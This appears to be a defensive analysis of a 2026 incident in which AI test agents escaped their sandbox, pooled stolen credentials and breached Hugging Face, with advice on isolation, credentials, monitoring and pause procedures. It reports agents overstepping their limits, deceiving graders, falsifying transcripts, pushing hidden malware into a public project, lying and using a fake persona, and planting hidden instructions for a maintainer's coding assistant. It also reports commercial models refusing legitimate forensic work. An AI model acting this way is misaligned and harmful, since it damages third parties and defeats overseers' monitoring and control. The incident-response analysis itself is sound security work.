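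- Give agents their own package mirror with no internet connection. Staff fill it from a separate machine, and agents can read from it but not write to it.
- Run each of the agent's builds in a temporary virtual machine that has no release credentials and can contact only approved addresses.
- Give the agent a separate cloud account with no customer data and no right to change network settings.

The agent will sometimes have to wait for a package, and a person will have to release its finished work. If the company can adopt only one of these measures at first, the package mirror is a sensible choice because it most closely matches what failed at OpenAI.

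The company should then try to open forbidden connections from the mirror and the build server. A test run only from the agent's sandbox would confirm that the direct route is closed, which the company already knew. Forrester also recommends testing containment independently, removing unneeded outbound access and isolating package services. The same post promotes Forrester's AEGIS framework as the "first and only" one designed exclusively for threats from AI agents, but a company can follow this advice without it. Rapid7, which also promotes its own approach, suggests asking whether a test environment has "real containment or simply convenient isolation".

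### Whether to disconnect completely

Some experts want to go further and air-gap the agents, which means running them on equipment with no physical connection to the internet or to other company systems. Harpreet Sidhu, Accenture's head of cybersecurity, told Alspach (2026) in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore" for testing the most capable models. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said developers should definitely consider it. In the same article, Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology promoted his company's test centre as a safe place for such work.

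Sidhu has a good case for using an air gap in tests of attack skills. A real air gap would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, and the extra work of carrying packages in by hand is reasonable for a test this dangerous. It would not have protected other machines on the same side of the gap, so the agents would still need sandboxes. An air gap is impractical for most businesses because they use models that run on a provider's servers, and the gap would cut off access to the model. A coding agent that has to update a live website can't work behind one either.

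Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside reviewers, doubts that better isolation can be enough, even for AI developers. She told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will search for holes if they have the same motives. Her solution is to develop models that are not motivated to cheat. A company that only buys access to a model can't do that, but it can choose which services its agents reach. Where it can, it should remove the connection to a service instead of hardening the service, since a more capable agent may find a new flaw.

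## Credentials, permissions and the inventory of agents

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package registry, but this gave them no rights on anyone else's systems. They relied heavily on credentials to get those rights. They found some credentials in public, took more powerful ones from machines they had broken into, and shared both kinds with agents working on other tasks.

### How the agents collected and shared credentials

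OpenAI's agents began their June 26 takeover with the registry credential they shared. A flaw in the registry let them exchange it for an administrator's credential.

Outside OpenAI, agents picked up credentials that other people had left in public. On July 9, one found a login for an outside storage service in an archive of text that people had pasted online. Agents were uploading files to the account 45 minutes later. The next day, an agent found the 14 Hugging Face tokens (strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password). Before posting them on the message board, it checked that the accounts could write to Hugging Face as well as read from it. Write access mattered because the attack on Hugging Face began with an upload.

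On July 11, live production credentials appeared on the message board within 26 minutes after the uploaded dataset exposed a Hugging Face server's secrets. Agents working on other tasks then used them. According to OpenAI, one agent running on GPT-5.6 used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset, without having to break into a server itself.

Hugging Face described the next steps in its July reconstruction, which Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) quotes at length. A password with no expiry date, stored on a worker, opened an internal database. Agents then read a single stored object that held 136 keys. One was for the company's VPN, its private staff network, and agents used it to enrol devices 181 times. Another belonged to a service that connects users to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had shared one credential across the clusters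 and given it full administrator rights, so it gave agents access to two of them within a second.

On June 26, the agents defeated an authentication control (a check on who is asking for access) when OpenAI's registry accepted a forged token and returned a valid one with administrator rights. Delinea, which sells identity security software, concludes that the agents never had to defeat such a control, which is broadly right only for the Hugging Face part of the attack. The agents got in there through flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and the credentials they presented afterwards were genuine or made with genuine keys. Delinea also counts ten of the 12 steps at Hugging Face as reads of credentials, but its own step-by-step list labels only four that way and labels another as running code through a software flaw. A company that tidied up its credentials but left such flaws open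 would still be at risk.

### What each control would have stopped

None of the usual credential controls repairs a software flaw. They mostly affect how far an agent gets after finding one.

Giving each of OpenAI's agents its own identity would have let the registry confine each one to its own folder, where other agents couldn't read its notes. That would have blocked the first message board but not the second, which agents built without logging in. The June takeover would probably still have worked, since an agent could have started from its own credential. But separate identities would have given OpenAI a clearer record of which agent did what, and let it cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

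Many companies lack such a record. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) describes a survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries, in which 53% said their organisations log agent activity under a developer's identity or token. After an incident, their investigators must first separate the developer's actions from the agent's. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to give each agent one lasting identity with time-limited rights, instead of creating a new identity for every task. This suits a company with a few dozen agents, but OpenAI had tens of thousands of test agents and would have needed a separate identity for each run to tell them apart.

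Short-lived tokens expire after minutes or hours, and programs that use them request replacements. If Hugging Face's leaked credentials had lasted only 15 minutes, they would have expired before they reached the message board. Some tokens that agents created on Hugging Face's clusters lasted 24 hours. A lifetime that long would have helped much less, because the agents needed only about eight hours to get from their first command on a worker to administrator access.

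Even a very short token lifetime does little against an agent that still controls the machine, because the agent can collect each new token as it arrives. The agents' control program did something similar, uploading a Hugging Face worker's current temporary credentials whenever it started there. A stricter method ties each token to the machine that received it, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere. This would have made many of the credentials on the message board useless, although an agent on the original machine could still have sent requests on behalf of the others.

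Least privilege limits what a credential can do while it remains valid. If the 14 exposed tokens had allowed only downloads, agents could not have used them to upload the dataset. Inside Hugging Face, permissions stopped the GPT-5.6 agent that tried to read secrets across a cluster, but another agent created tokens for a storage component with much broader rights than the worker it had taken over. Hugging Face has since stopped its workers from fetching the credentials of the machines they run on. It could also split up a store like the one with 136 keys, so that each service can read only its own keys. Even then, an agent that takes over a program gets the credentials the program needs for its work.

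Companies can also scan for exposed secrets. Many tokens follow a recognisable pattern, so a program can search files and public sites for them, check whether they still work, and alert the owner or cancel them. The 14 tokens were in a dataset on Hugging Face's own site, where the company or the tokens' owners could have found them first. Cancelling them would probably have delayed the agents without stopping them, because agents had found six other Hugging Face tokens in May and anyone can open an account for free. Scanning public sites would have missed the keys that agents read from live servers. Akeyless, which sells software for managing credentials, reasonably advises companies to assume that a secret will leak and to make sure it expires quickly.

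When a credential leaks, the company has to cancel it before an intruder can use it to get one with more access. In the survey that Riley describes, companies took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials and keys, and 60% still had to remove a program's access manually. The July agents were spreading through Hugging Face's clusters within hours. Ping Identity's *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security* treats replacing credentials as a main containment step. Hugging Face took this step and also advised its users to replace their own access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

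Signing keys are harder to replace. A service uses its signing key to mark login tokens as genuine, so a thief who has the key can keep making valid tokens even as the service cancels earlier ones. Replacing the key can invalidate every token the service has issued, and Delinea says teams put it off because of the disruption.

Agents stole the registry's signing key on July 13, but OpenAI didn't detect the theft at the time and so had no reason to replace the key. If it had replaced the key automatically every day or two, the leftover copy that agents used on July 19 would have been useless.

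Agents also took a signing key from Hugging Face. Delinea, relying on Hugging Face's July account, writes that the agents were seen using tokens forged with the key to read only their own datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent had used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account.

### Insider risk or inherited risk

Many large companies already have programmes for insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Rob Schuett of DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, argues that companies should treat AI agents the same way. He recommends giving each agent only the access it needs, watching what it does and tracing its actions to the person who started it. In May, before the breach, the identity company Okta published *AI agents are the new insider threat*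 (Rasmussen, 2026), which presents a similar argument from Mrityunjay Gautam, Instacart's head of security.

Schuett supports the argument with an experiment. A DTEX team told an agent called Hermes to find certain sensitive files on a company computer and send them to a phone through the messaging app Telegram. The agent downloaded its own compression tool and split the archive to fit Telegram's size limit. In another run, when Telegram failed, it uploaded the data to a public file-sharing site. It did this under the employee's credentials, so the activity looked normal. The experiment demonstrates well why agents need their own identities, but it is weaker evidence that an agent will turn against its employer, because the team had told it to take the files.

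Others, including Cosgrove (2026) in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argue that agents mostly expose weaknesses a company already had. Centric Consulting explains that employees change jobs without losing their old access, managers copy permissions from one person to the next, and "temporary" file shares stay open for years. Employees seldom come across everything they could open, but an agent can retrieve it in response to an ordinary request.

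Much of what happened at Hugging Face fits this view, since the permanent password and the shared cluster credential existed before the agents arrived. Archer, which sells risk-management software, makes a similar argument but accepts that the speed is new, because an agent can misuse standing permissions before anyone reviews a log.

In July, what an agent could reach depended on what agents with unrelated tasks had posted on the message board. This is a problem for the insider view, which assumes that each agent has a known job and known access. The GPT-5.6 agent that read the ten protected rows used a credential that another agent had obtained, so nobody could have predicted this from its own permissions. The insider comparison works best inside OpenAI, where agents misused access that the company had given them, whereas at Hugging Face they were outsiders using stolen credentials.

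Agents that pool credentials can also gain access that none of them inherited. Hugging Face protected its source code with a network restriction and a login, and agents got past them with a VPN key and a code-repository key. Suppose that in another company one agent can read a VPN key and another can read a repository key. Neither can reach the code alone, so someone reviewing each agent separately would find nothing wrong. Both keys may have been exposed for a long time, but once the agents can leave each other notes, they can share the keys and both reach the code.

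A company with ten agents would have 45 such pairs to check, before considering larger groups. It is simpler to treat agents as one user if they can all write to the same place. The company can then add up everything they can reach and ask whether it would allow any employee that much access.

### What an inventory of agents should record

A company can do this only if it knows which agents it has. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), an October article in CRN, a trade publication for companies that resell and install technology, gathers advice on this. In it, Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv called visibility the "largest gap" in the industries she works with most closely. She said many organisations have no reliable inventory of where their agents operate, which identities they use, what data they can reach and what they can do.

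Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros asks clients whether their agents keep proper logs, whether anyone captures those logs, and who has which permissions. Fred Rica of the consultancy BDO says that many businesses still have no central way to control their agents. Pez Nikpour of Slalom, another consultancy, wants agents to have a named owner who is accountable when something goes wrong, and a stated purpose to compare their actions against.

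All of these firms sell related services, and Giglio's has a product for finding agents and collecting their logs. Their advice is still sensible, and most of it costs little to follow. But OpenAI's staff knew roughly what was running before they let the test continue on June 27, because they had traced the alert to ExploitGym and found the message board. A missing inventory was therefore not the main failure. Nikpour's point about ownership is closer to what went wrong, since the people who found the problem did not get it stopped.

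An inventory entry should give a responder enough information to judge an agent's behaviour and shut the agent down without first finding the person who built it. Here is an invented example for a wholesaler that uses an agent to check invoices.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and purpose | Invoice checker: compares supplier invoices with purchase orders and flags differences |
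| Owner | Maria Lopez, accounts payable manager; deputy, Tom Reid |
| Location and model | Virtual machine in the finance cloud account; model from an outside provider |
| Identity | Its own account, "invoice-checker", which no person or other program uses |
| Credentials | Accounting-system token, expires after 15 minutes; model-provider key, replaced every 30 days |
| Data it can read | Invoices and purchase orders from the past 24 months |
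| Actions it can take | Add a comment to an invoice; cannot approve, pay or change bank details |
| Places it shares with other agents | Finance file store, read only; invoice comments, which the payment-reminder agent also reads |
| Logs | Every action, sent to a store that the agent cannot change |
| How to stop it | On-call engineer disables the account, cancels both credentials and shuts down the virtual machine; last drill took four minutes |
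| Next review | January 15, or earlier if its purpose or permissions change |

The row on shared places is the main addition from July. In the example, the invoice checker can't write to the file store, but it can leave comments that another agent reads, so the two agents could use the comments as a message board. If the company accepts this risk, it should review the two agents' permissions together.

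The logs need to be outside the agent's control because some of the July agents tried to erase or alter records of their work to fool the automated grader. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used. Good logs let a company answer the question Microsoft recommends preparing for: "what happened, under what authority, and what changed?"

### How many companies can list their agents

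The closest figure for agent inventories comes from Larridin, which sells software for measuring how companies use AI. It surveyed more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and 38% had a complete inventory of the AI applications in use. The share with a complete inventory of agents is probably lower, because one application can run many agents and employees can often start new ones themselves.

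The identity-software company Saviynt and the research group Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 235 security chiefs and other senior security leaders at large enterprises. Dataconomy reports that 92% of the organisations lacked "full visibility" into their AI identities. That wording makes a high figure likely, since a careful security chief might hesitate to claim full visibility of anything. More concretely, three-quarters of the organisations had discovered unauthorised AI tools running with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring.

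Palo Alto Networks, which also sells identity products, commissioned a larger survey of 2,930 security decision-makers in 20 countries, according to iTnews' *2026 Identity Security Landscape*. One question was "Which identity security controls does your organization apply across the AI agent lifecycle?" Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that most organisations could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access or when their permissions ended. The question is about controls, so a company could name several without knowing how many agents it has.

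Unapproved tools make any inventory of agents less reliable. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 respondents for the software company AvePoint, found that 17.6% of organisations did not know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness, since companies may become less sure once they start looking.

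In Palo Alto Networks' separate cloud survey, two in five organisations said they could not reconstruct what an agent had done, including 46% of those in financial services. Yet 97% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI applications and supply chain. The sponsors of these surveys benefit when the gaps look large, but respondents have reasons to make their companies look competent, so the results are subject to bias in both directions.

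A company without a list of its agents could start with its records of issued credentials, because an agent needs access to do anything useful in a protected system. Those records won't identify agents that run under an employee's own login. To find those, the company can look for accounts that are active through the night or perform hundreds of actions a minute, then ask their owners what is running.

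## Alerts, escalation and stopping agents

OpenAI's staff saw three warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. To shut an agent down, a company has to detect what it is doing, understand what that means, and give someone the authority and technical means to stop it. OpenAI detected something each time, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

The internal team that noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May had the first chance to act. OpenAI has since traced the first file that agents left in the registry to April 20, about five weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report does not name the team or explain what it decided. Late May would have been the easiest time to stop the agents, because they did not gain control of the registry for another month and the research model that later led the attack was still in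 training, learning from what it could get away with.

The June 27 alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym. They also found the message board and saw that agents were using the registry to reach other parts of the network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a sweep may have looked like part of the exercise.

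So the responders had detected the activity and understood much of it, but they misjudged how serious it was. They apparently missed the administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before. Stopping the test that day would have prevented agents from running commands on the registry, which they first did on June 29. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" against stopping, which leaves it unclear who had the authority to decide. Its August plan includes clarifying who may pause a run.

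Staff found the administrator accounts on July 5, almost nine days after agents created them, and only because the registry crashed. This time they had the authority and the means to act, and they took the registry offline the same day. But nobody had told their leaders about the message board, which the June responders had identified eight days earlier, and testing resumed on July 7.

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research and advisory firm IANS, collects reactions from experts who work with the firm. One of them, Jake Williams, says OpenAI's security team knew that agents were exploiting the registry but added no monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". The criticism looks fair, since the measures OpenAI lists for July 5 and 6 include no new monitoring.

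Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test during the attack on Hugging Face. One warning sign came on July 9, when the network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. Many of the messages on the board were also folder names in readable English, including a notice that an agent could now run its own code on Modal. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to hide from human reviewers, so anyone who read the folder list would probably have realised that something was wrong.

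The next alert came at 12:03 on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the registry's access rights. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, just over five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets, broke out of the registry's container and created another administrator account. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay was spent finding the cause and how much was spent halting the runs.

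Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers the agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 sections of the registry that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported shutting down the whole family of research models by July 23, then found another, lightly used version and shut it down on July 29. By then staff knew what was wrong and had the authority to act, but they lacked a quick way to find and stop everything.

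### What OpenAI now requires

The technical report's admission that early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response becomes "should have" in OpenAI's blog post from the same day.

OpenAI's main change is to require automated monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitor checks a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the July tests.

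When the monitor detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those paged may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt every run of a particular test, type of agent or type of workload at once, which would have helped on July 19. It was also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on a framework that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate.

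Pausing the tests within an hour of the July 19 alert would have stopped the agents about an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets. A one-hour limit would have been too slow to contain the credentials that leaked from Hugging Face on July 11, because agents shared them within 26 minutes, but it would still have stopped the agents more than ten hours before they ran their first command there.

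The most useful part is that staff would now need a reason to let the test run, whereas in June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. But the effect of the new rule depends heavily on what counts as a false alert. The June responders correctly traced the port sweep to an authorised test, and if that explanation is enough to dismiss an alert, the rule would have changed nothing. OpenAI plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary reasons to escalate in themselves, and the June responders had found evidence of both.

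Pausing agents by default can also take up a lot of staff time. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would get 20 false pages a day, and ruling them out would take ten hours if each took the full 30 minutes. People who get that many false pages tend to start dismissing them. OpenAI has not published its monitor's false-alarm rate.

### Would the monitor have caught the July agents?

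OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible because when Hugging Face's server first exposed its secrets, at 04:38 on July 11, agents had been back on the internet for more than three days and on their new message board for two and a half days. The monitor would have had many chances to catch them, and OpenAI describes the models as highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the grader.

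But OpenAI was judging the monitor on an incident it had already studied. For its review of past runs, it used its investigation's findings to improve the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) on the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the monitor should do well on the July records. A fairer test would use incidents that weren't used to tune the monitor, and would also count false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran such a test, and METR's reviewers did not check the claim.

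The reviewers found that agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated contained small-scale falsification of this kind. OpenAI found no effect on the logs its own monitors read. Even so, a company that relies on an agent's account of its actions should compare it with separate records, such as network logs.

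OpenAI is probably right that someone would have been paged. But it has not shown that this person would have stopped the test, and the people who received an alert in June did not. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the monitor.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face had a similar problem with escalation. Several of its security tools detected parts of the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology firm noze of the account Hugging Face released on July 27. But its systems didn't raise the severity of those alerts as they should have, and nobody connected them while the attack was spreading. Hugging Face's first disclosure credits its AI system with connecting the signals, which is consistent with the later account if the system did so late.

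The volume of activity made the attack harder to see. Of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions, 7,677 happened on Saturday, July 11, and many companies have fewer people watching on weekends. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that staff had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agents kept trying new routes. A human analyst might reasonably dismiss any one of those events.

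The agents also sent their commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, including datasets on Hugging Face's site. An alarm for connections to disreputable websites would have missed this traffic.

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, or about one in every 210 of the 17,600 recorded actions. A program that processes datasets has little need for those keys, so a few refusals in a row would justify waking someone up. Reviewing 84 refusals would be much easier than reviewing every action, though a company would have to know in advance which refusals matter.

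SANS, a security training organisation, recommends decoys for the same reason. The agents' early probes were individually too minor to trigger escalation, but no legitimate program should ever use a fake credential, so any attempt to use one is a strong sign of an intrusion. The July agents would probably have tried a fake credential, since one of them tested the Hugging Face tokens it found before sharing them. OpenAI is adding decoys too. A small company can afford them, but it needs someone to respond to the alerts.

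Hugging Face ended the intrusion on July 13 by cutting off the agents' network access. The agents had scrambled much of the data they took, which made the clean-up harder. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and staff had to work out the scrambling to find the rest. A company that stopped at the simple search would have left many stolen credentials working.

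### When commercial AI models refuse to help

Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the commercial models that "refused a large part of" Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, according to the passage Forlini quotes.

Hugging Face ran the replacement model, GLM-5.2, in a compressed version that needs less computing power. The model decoded the scrambled data and helped staff list the exposed credentials. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, which was full of live credentials, away from an outside provider. That would have been a good reason to use such a model even if commercial ones had done the work.

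The law firm Allens used this experience to advise company boards. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, Bloch writes that organisations may need a trusted, self-hosted model for incident response and should have it ready in advance, like backups and forensic tools. She suggests that boards ask whether the company could use AI effectively during an incident and whether it has rehearsed an attack by autonomous agents.

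Hugging Face later reported that the models refused a large part of the work, so Bloch slightly overstates the problem when she writes that the filters blocked every forensic query. The refusals affected the investigation more than the detection, because Hugging Face's own AI system had already flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time the switch took. The advice is still sound for a company that would have to read thousands of log entries quickly, but a company without good logs should improve them first.

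Some companies may prefer to ask their AI provider for an exemption from its filters. SANS argues that "an exception process is not a fallback", and that only a model the company has already tested counts as one. This is a little strict, because an exemption arranged months earlier could work well, although one requested during an attack probably wouldn't. A small company that can't run a large model could ask whether its incident-response contractor has one ready.

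Before relying on a model to investigate an incident, staff should test it on logs from an old incident or a practice attack and check how much it gets right. The model should run without internet access or permission to change anything, because it will read text that an attacker wrote. The July agents printed text designed to mislead OpenAI's automated grader, and an attacker could mislead an automated investigator the same way. SANS also warns that the Hugging Face logs contained agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software, so a person needs to check important findings against the original records.

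### A response procedure for a company

The procedure below combines ideas from OpenAI (the 30-minute rule), IANS (the written thresholds and the investigation before a restart), SANS (the decoys) and Hugging Face (paging at any hour). The other time limits are suggestions, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

| Time limit | Decision | Who decides | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
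| 5 minutes after the event | Does this need a person? | The alert system, using written rules | It pages the on-call engineer about network sweeps, new accounts, borrowed credentials, refused requests for secrets, messages between unrelated agents, or any use of a decoy |
| 15 minutes after the page | Has anyone answered? | The alert system | It pauses the agent and pages a deputy |
| 30 minutes after the page | Pause or continue? | The on-call engineer, without needing the owner's permission | The engineer pauses the agent unless there is proof that the alert is false |
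| 1 hour after the page | How much else should stop? | The incident lead | The lead stops every agent that shares a credential or storage with the first, cancels their credentials and preserves the logs |
| 4 hours after the page | What did the agents reach? | The incident lead, with analysts | The team treats every credential on the affected machines as stolen and starts replacing them |
| 24 hours after the page | Whom should the company tell? | A named executive, with legal advice | The company contacts any organisation whose systems or credentials appear in the logs; the law may require faster notice |
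| No time limit | Can the agent restart? | A manager who is not responsible for the agent's project | The agent stays off |

The written rules should state that an alert is not a false alarm just because the activity was part of the test, since an agent can enter systems it shouldn't while doing its assigned job.

The engineer needs a pause control that works from outside the agent's environment, since an agent with administrator rights could interfere with one inside it. Pausing may not be enough if the agent has started programs elsewhere. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents' control program checked for new instructions every five seconds and would have kept running after the agent that installed it stopped. So within the first hour, the incident lead cancels credentials and looks for new accounts and machines.

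Before approving a restart, the manager should read all earlier alerts about the agent and speak to the people who handled those alerts. At OpenAI, this would probably have revealed the message board before July 7. The manager should also require new monitoring on the route the agent used and have someone try that route repeatedly for several days, because OpenAI's July repair appeared to work at first.

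A company should rehearse the procedure on a weekend, without the usual expert, and time how long it takes to stop a harmless test agent. It also needs to decide in advance how an agent's work will get done while the agent is stopped. Pausing an invoice checker for an afternoon does little harm, but an agent that schedules hospital staff or releases payments needs a manual substitute, or the on-call engineer will hesitate to stop it.

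## Arctic Wolf's case for human oversight

A pause rule only works if someone uses it. Arctic Wolf, whose monitoring service pairs analysts with AI agents, centres its advice on people. Dan Schiappa, its president of technology and services, argues for human oversight in *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy* (2026), which appeared on the South African technology site ITWeb on October 13. Arctic Wolf issued the article itself, and the article ends by promoting the company's service.

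### Schiappa's argument

Schiappa draws on OpenAI's breach and two other cases. In one, Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The other, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, involved an agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project.

He argues that the agents exploited the kinds of weakness that security teams have dealt with for years, and that only their speed and persistence were new. He thinks companies have less human oversight than most boards assume, because they are installing AI faster than they are arranging for people to watch it. In his account, the worst outcome was stopped by "a human, with the right visibility, positioned to notice and act" in time. He concludes that autonomy without a security model is a liability, and that AI budgets should include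 security and the people who run it from the first day.

Budgeting early for security is sensible, but OpenAI's case is an odd example to support it, because OpenAI had a sandbox, network controls, a monitoring tool and staff on call. Most people would call that a security model. Schiappa doesn't define the term or offer evidence of what boards assume, so his argument depends mostly on the claim about the well-placed human.

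### How well the article matches the incident reports

Schiappa's account of the OpenAI breach starts with an agent that can't solve a benchmark task and discovers it can talk to other agents through the package registry. This is roughly how the July message board began. But OpenAI traces the first board to training runs in May, and one of its teams noticed activity there late that month. Schiappa leaves this out, which makes it look as if the agents simply acted too fast for the staff to respond, though lack of time was only part of the problem.

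He describes the outside researchers' work accurately but exaggerates when he writes that OpenAI needed them "just to explain its own incident". OpenAI ran its own investigation, and METR's reviewers were there to form an independent view of how the agents behaved.

The Anthropic case fits his argument worst. He argues that all three cases have human intervention in common, but nobody intervened in this one, and human review found the intrusions only after they had happened. Anthropic began going through old test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs, and that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed anything at the time.

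### The student and the maintainer

The British case is the best evidence for Schiappa's argument. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such actions are in other conditions.

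AISI had given these agents open internet access, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous requests. In some runs it had given the agent the wrong instructions, so the agent believed it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. The wrong instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions.

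In the most serious run, an agent wrongly concluded that a real developer's public projects were a way into its simulated target. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it had matched the developer's email domain to one it found in its test environment. The agent proposed a change containing hidden malware to one of the projects, a network scanner. A maintainer, who decides which changes go into a project, has to approve such a change before it takes effect.

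Schiappa writes that the maintainer caught the malware, but a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, gives much of the credit to Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his CV when he saw the proposed change and posted a public warning that it contained malware.

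The agent replied that the code was harmless, edited it, and claimed the suspicious part was left over from private testing. Then it opened a second account as an invented German engineer, who said she had reviewed the change and wanted the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and found that he was right. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons.

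People did stop the attack, but it took two of them, and the one who raised the alarm was a student with no role in the project. A company can't count on an outsider happening to notice an attack. Schiappa may have followed AISI's summary, which also credits the maintainer and mentions a member of the public only briefly.

The agent also tried to bypass the maintainer. It emailed the maintainer and another developer, in some cases with malicious downloads, to try to steal login details that would let it approve its own change. It also left hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant on another of the maintainer's projects. If either attempt had worked, the maintainer might never have had the chance to refuse. Accounts that can approve changes need strong authentication, because an attacker who takes one over can give the approval meant to come from a human.

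AISI draws a less comfortable lesson from the case than Schiappa does, writing that the margin was sometimes narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is tightening network controls and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. AISI's reading seems better, because one refusal shows that people can stop such an attack but not how often they will, and the next agent may lie more convincingly.

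Schiappa could have made more of AISI's internal response. On July 28, a security tool flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The misbehaviour had started three days earlier, so it was not detected early. But a company could copy the response, since it depended on an alert and a team with the power to act on it.

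### What a person needs in order to stop an agent

Human oversight worked in some of these cases and failed in others, depending mostly on whether people had time to act, understood what they saw, and had the authority to stop it.

| Case | Time | Understanding | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public software project, July | Ample: the code had to wait for approval | A student tested the code | The maintainer could refuse it | The maintainer rejected the code |
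| OpenAI, June 27 | Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face | Partial: staff missed how serious it was | Unclear | The test continued |
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hours | Came late | Yes | Staff cut the agents off after nearly two days |
| AISI, July 28 | Three days after the activity began | Came quickly after the alert | Yes | Staff stopped all runs within an hour |
| Anthropic's tests | None: nobody was aware of the intrusions | Came with the later review | Yes, but too late to matter | Staff found the intrusions afterwards |

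OpenAI's decision in June is the strongest evidence against Schiappa's case for human oversight, because staff saw the activity and let it continue. He could answer that they lacked "the right visibility". But if he explains every failure by saying that the person was poorly positioned to oversee the system, his claim can't be disproved and is of little use to a company. To make it useful, he would have to specify in advance what that person needs.

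The maintainer had time because nothing would happen without approval. Most people who monitor AI agents lack that time because the agent carries on until somebody intervenes. A company can give its reviewers time by making its agents wait for approval before they do anything that is hard to reverse, such as releasing software, paying a supplier or changing who has access to a system. The list of these actions has to be short, because someone who must approve 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading.

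This doesn't work against an intruder, because an intruder won't ask for permission. Hugging Face could only watch for the agents and shut them out. In a statement quoted by SecurityBrief UK, the company says "we detected and dissected it largely with AI of our own". Schiappa's account depends on a human noticing in time and gives AI little role in detection, although his company's product also relies on AI for this.

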